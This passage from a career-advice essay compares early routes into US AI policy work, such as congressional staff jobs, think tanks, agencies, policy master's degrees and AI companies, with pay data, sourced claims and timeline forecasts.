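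The donors' position has changed more. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Examiner reports that in the same year Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stands to profit personally from the stake, but if the charity keeps it, the charity will have more to give away when Anthropic does well. The change is therefore unlikely to satisfy critics who worry mainly about the donors' beliefs.

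Congress could avoid the problem by paying for its own experts. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting an AI fellow to his personal staff in October 2026, and others in the House may follow, according to Irwin. He wanted someone with a background in AI, policy research or national security, and many people leaving junior think tank jobs have one.

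## Whether another first job would teach more

People who want to work in Congress can start there instead of spending two years at a think tank first. Others begin in a federal agency, take a master's degree in policy or look for policy work at an AI company. No study seems to have followed similar people through these different routes, so a comparison has to rely on job descriptions, pay records and the judgement of people who know Washington.

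### Starting in Congress

A new graduate often joins a congressional office as a staff assistant. HVAPS's *Member and Committee Openings* (2026), a House job bulletin, lists one such job with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, paying $50,000 to $55,000 a year. The assistant answers the phone, greets visitors, processes mail, arranges Capitol tours and handles constituents' requests for flags. The Senate Employment Office says staff assistants in the Senate may also drive the senator to events.

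The next job is often legislative correspondent, which mainly involves drafting replies to constituents. Legislative assistants do much more policy work. They draft bills and amendments, recommend how to vote, and brief the member before hearings.

| Post | Experience Senate offices prefer | Median House pay, 2024 | Median time in post, House, 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | 0–2 years | $58,920 | 0.9 years |
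| Legislative correspondent | 0–2 years or more | $66,866 | 0.8 years |
| Legislative assistant | 3–5 years or more | $78,605 | 1.2 years |
| Legislative director | "Substantial" | $120,715 | 1.7 years |

The pay figures, in 2025 dollars, come from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* (2025). The times in post come from an older analysis by the same agency, which measured how long people had been in their current job. Complete stays may be longer, and the figures don't separate people who left a post for a promotion from those who left Congress.

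80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* estimates that people can often move into legislative work after one or two years, and that the strongest may go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three. A research assistant at RAND could still be in the same job at that point.

Entry-level jobs in House offices are getting harder to find. Omar Awan, a former House official who now runs a platform for data on congressional staff, reports in *When Interns Become Infrastructure* that the number of staff assistants, legislative correspondents and aides in those offices fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025. Over the same period, the offices took on many more interns. Only 13% of House interns since 2009 have stayed or come back. Many were students who may never have wanted a permanent job, so someone determined to stay probably has better odds.

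Casar's assistant earns at least $17,000 a year less than a new CSET analyst can expect, though CSET wants two years of research experience first. House offices must pay staff at least $45,000. Anne Meeker, a former congressional staffer, told Roll Call (*Can knowledge be power?*, 2026) that such salaries make it hard for people who support children or parents to take these jobs. Staff often work 60 hours or more a week when Congress is in session. They nearly always have to pick a party, and they can lose their jobs if their boss loses an election. But working in Congress can lead to a wide range of later jobs, including in committees, agencies, think tanks and lobbying.

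### Three years in Congress or three at a think tank

80,000 Hours claims that three years on a congressional staff "often signals deeper, more applied" knowledge of policy and politics than three years at a think tank, but it cites no source. Its separate guide to congressional jobs draws on books, a few studies and conversations with four people: a current staffer, a former intern and two senior federal employees, one of them a former staffer. 80,000 Hours doesn't say that any of the four had worked at a think tank. It also warns that there is little evidence about staffers' role in making laws, and that its conclusions could change.

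Some evidence supports part of the claim. The *Congressional Capacity Brief*, a summary of findings about congressional staff, reports that those who have worked in Congress longer know measurably more about its procedures and about important policy topics. This suggests that people learn on the job, although those who understand Congress best may also be more likely to stay. Staff seem to get responsibility early, since most of those who manage policy portfolios have only one or two years' experience in Congress. Sara Hagedorn found in her 2015 dissertation, which 80,000 Hours quotes, that even the most junior staff help develop ideas and present them to the member. But none of this evidence compares congressional staff with people at think tanks.

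The word "signals" also matters because it concerns what employers infer about a person. Employers may also be paying partly for contacts. 80,000 Hours quotes a study of lobbyists who had once worked for a senator, which found that their revenue fell by an average of 24% when that senator left office, though their skills presumably hadn't declined. Congressional experience may therefore improve a person's job prospects more than their skills. The same problem arises when judging the careers of GovAI fellows.

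A graduate might spend a year on the front desk of a House office, a year answering letters and a year helping with legislation. They will then know how a member decides how to vote, what constituents are angry about and how a bill gets stuck. But they may have spent very little time on AI, since hardly any House office employs someone to work only on that. An analyst at CSET could spend all three years on AI and, by briefing people from several parts of government, learn more broadly how a policy looks to each of them. The analyst won't have had to persuade a member to support a bill that could lose them votes at home, though. Think tank jobs can also include clerical work, and assistants at CNAS book the catering.

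The claim is probably right about people who reach a legislative job quickly, if "applied" means knowing how to get something through Congress. A think tank probably teaches more to someone who would still be answering letters in the third year, or who wants to understand chips and model testing.

Working at a think tank first may also help people skip front-desk jobs in Congress. Many junior congressional staff come from think tanks, according to 80,000 Hours, and Senate offices want legislative assistants with policy experience, though not necessarily in Congress. Think tank experience may count for less in more senior jobs. Pablo José Hernández, who represents Puerto Rico in the House, advertised for a legislative director with at least three to five years in a congressional office (HVAPS, April 2026).

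### Starting in an agency

A junior official gets early practice at the skills think tanks teach worst, such as getting other offices to accept a draft. It is hard to generalise further because agency jobs vary so much, from designing research programmes to running laboratory experiments or managing defence contracts. For someone interested in AI, a good post might be at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for national security risks.

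There seem to be no figures comparable to those for the House on how fast junior agency staff gain responsibility. They probably gain it more slowly than staff in Congress, because departments are large and tend to be cautious. Newcomers may also have little time to study AI, judging by the officials who said they stopped learning once they joined the government.

The main drawback of an agency job is the wait before it starts. Applicants may wait months for a reply, and 80,000 Hours suggests applying at least nine months ahead for jobs that need a security clearance. Someone already working at a think tank can keep earning and learning while they wait. Career officials usually stay when the president changes, so an agency is a steadier start than Congress, though specialists were leaving the Commerce Department in 2025. Agencies also care more about graduate degrees than congressional offices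 do, so an official with only a bachelor's degree may eventually have to go back to university.

### Taking a master's degree first

Most full-time policy master's degrees take two academic years, with an internship in between. According to 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees*, students learn how the federal government works, practise writing policy memos, and can take courses on subjects such as export controls. At universities in Washington, DC, many teachers also hold policy jobs, so students meet people who may later hire or recommend them.

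Students' responsibilities grow less than those of people who choose the other options. The closest thing to a real task is often a final group project for an outside client, and students who want more have to find an internship or a part-time job.

The degree can also be very expensive. Two years of tuition at the top programmes costs about $62,000 to $132,000, and a full-time student who could have had a CSET analyst's job also gives up at least $144,000 in salary. But many students pay much less, and Princeton's policy school covers tuition for everyone it admits. Students in Washington can often work at the same time. Ryan Fedasiuk and Tina Huang both did research at CSET while studying for a master's at Georgetown.

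A master's opens up more senior jobs at agencies and think tanks, where people with only a bachelor's often struggle to advance. 80,000 Hours thinks a place on one of the best programmes is probably worth taking over most entry-level jobs in Congress, but it advises most people to work for one to three years before starting the degree. The average student is about 26 and has around three years' work experience. A junior think tank job can fill those years, and the supervisor can write a reference for the application.

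### Starting at an AI company

Policy staff at an AI company can see how engineers, lawyers and executives turn a safety framework into decisions about a particular model. 80,000 Hours thinks governance research jobs at these companies may offer real influence over how the companies handle risk, but warns that the staff could also help speed up the development of more capable AI.

This path may not be open to many new graduates. Huang, Claire Dennis and Rida Fayyaz all had policy or technical experience before they joined Google or Microsoft, though three people are too few to generalize from. It is also unknown how quickly responsibility grows for those who do start there in an entry-level job.

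A company probably pays better than a think tank, but the main drawbacks are less independence and possible damage to reputation. Company staff can't publish an article against their employer's position as easily as a CSET analyst can criticise the government. Some later move into government, but they can't go on an IPA assignment as CSET's staff can, and critics such as Senator Cruz may distrust them because of their past employer.

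### If the important decisions come soon

A graduate who joins a think tank in January 2027 and stays for the usual two or three years will leave between January 2029 and January 2030. That may be too late if governments make the most important decisions about AI before then.

Some forecasters expect AI to change enormously in that time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, and they want companies to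 pause or slow development now. If their dates are right, someone who starts in January will still be a junior analyst when governments have to respond.

The biggest reason for the update was a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

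The group's earlier forecasts show how quickly such dates can move. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they changed the dates a great deal. Even under Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive, the acceleration implied by METR's report had less than a 4% chance. Such a model could be wrong again in either direction, although each of the AI Futures Project's updates in 2026 brought the dates closer.

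Other people's dates vary just as much. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain sceptical. Someone who starts a two-year job now could still finish it before Patel's date, but hardly anyone could finish any kind of training before Christiano's.

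Short timelines also count against the other ways to start, often more strongly. A full-time master's that begins in autumn 2027 ends in 2029. A staff assistant hired this winter may still be answering letters at the end of 2027, and an agency applicant could spend much of the year waiting for a clearance. A CSET analyst, by contrast, can help brief officials about AI within months.

Juniors can be useful before their training ends, as Will Hunt was when he testified to Congress. 80,000 Hours thinks people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy, though it gives no data. How soon a junior becomes useful depends heavily on the project. An analyst who is worried about 2027 would do better to write short memos than a study like *Harnessed Lightning*, which would take too long.

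The response to COVID-19 also supports preparing first. Governments turned to people who had worked on biosecurity for years, and 80,000 Hours warns that those who switch to a subject once a crisis starts may be too late. But nobody who starts in 2027 will have years of expertise by 2028, so the example supports learning the basics now more strongly than it supports a three-year apprenticeship. 80,000 Hours still recommends investing in skills and contacts, except for people who are highly confident that human-level AI is fairly likely by 2027. It gave that advice before the November forecasts, and someone who fully trusts those forecasts might now fall under the exception.

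Forecasts of what AI can do also don't predict when governments will act. Governments might act early, or they might spend years correcting their first attempt, as the Commerce Department did with its chip controls. If corrections take years, people who finish their training in 2029 could be useful. However, if AI does research better than experts by then, an analyst's research skills may be worth little, while officials and congressional staff may still matter because people trust them to make or approve decisions. This is speculative, but it gives people with short timelines a reason to get into government early if they can.

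### Which start suits whom

A job in Congress makes the most sense for US citizens who like working with people, can put up with long hours and low pay, and are happy to work for one party. It especially suits people with only a bachelor's degree who want influence quickly and don't mind spending most of the day on subjects other than AI.

A think tank suits people who would rather do research, especially if they already have some research experience. According to 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter*, technical knowledge also counts for more at think tanks and agencies than in most congressional jobs. Someone who can program and has the patience for official procedures could apply to an agency while working at a think tank and, when an offer comes, choose the job that would teach more.

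A full-time master's is best for people who are changing profession, or who have worked for a few years and found that they need the degree to advance. It makes little sense for anyone who expects the decisive choices about AI to come before 2029, unless they can work in policy while they study. A job at an AI company is a more realistic start for someone who has technical or policy experience and has thought about what they would do if they disagreed with their employer.

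Foreign graduates have fewer options because congressional offices also usually want US citizens. A fellowship in London may be their most practical way to start.
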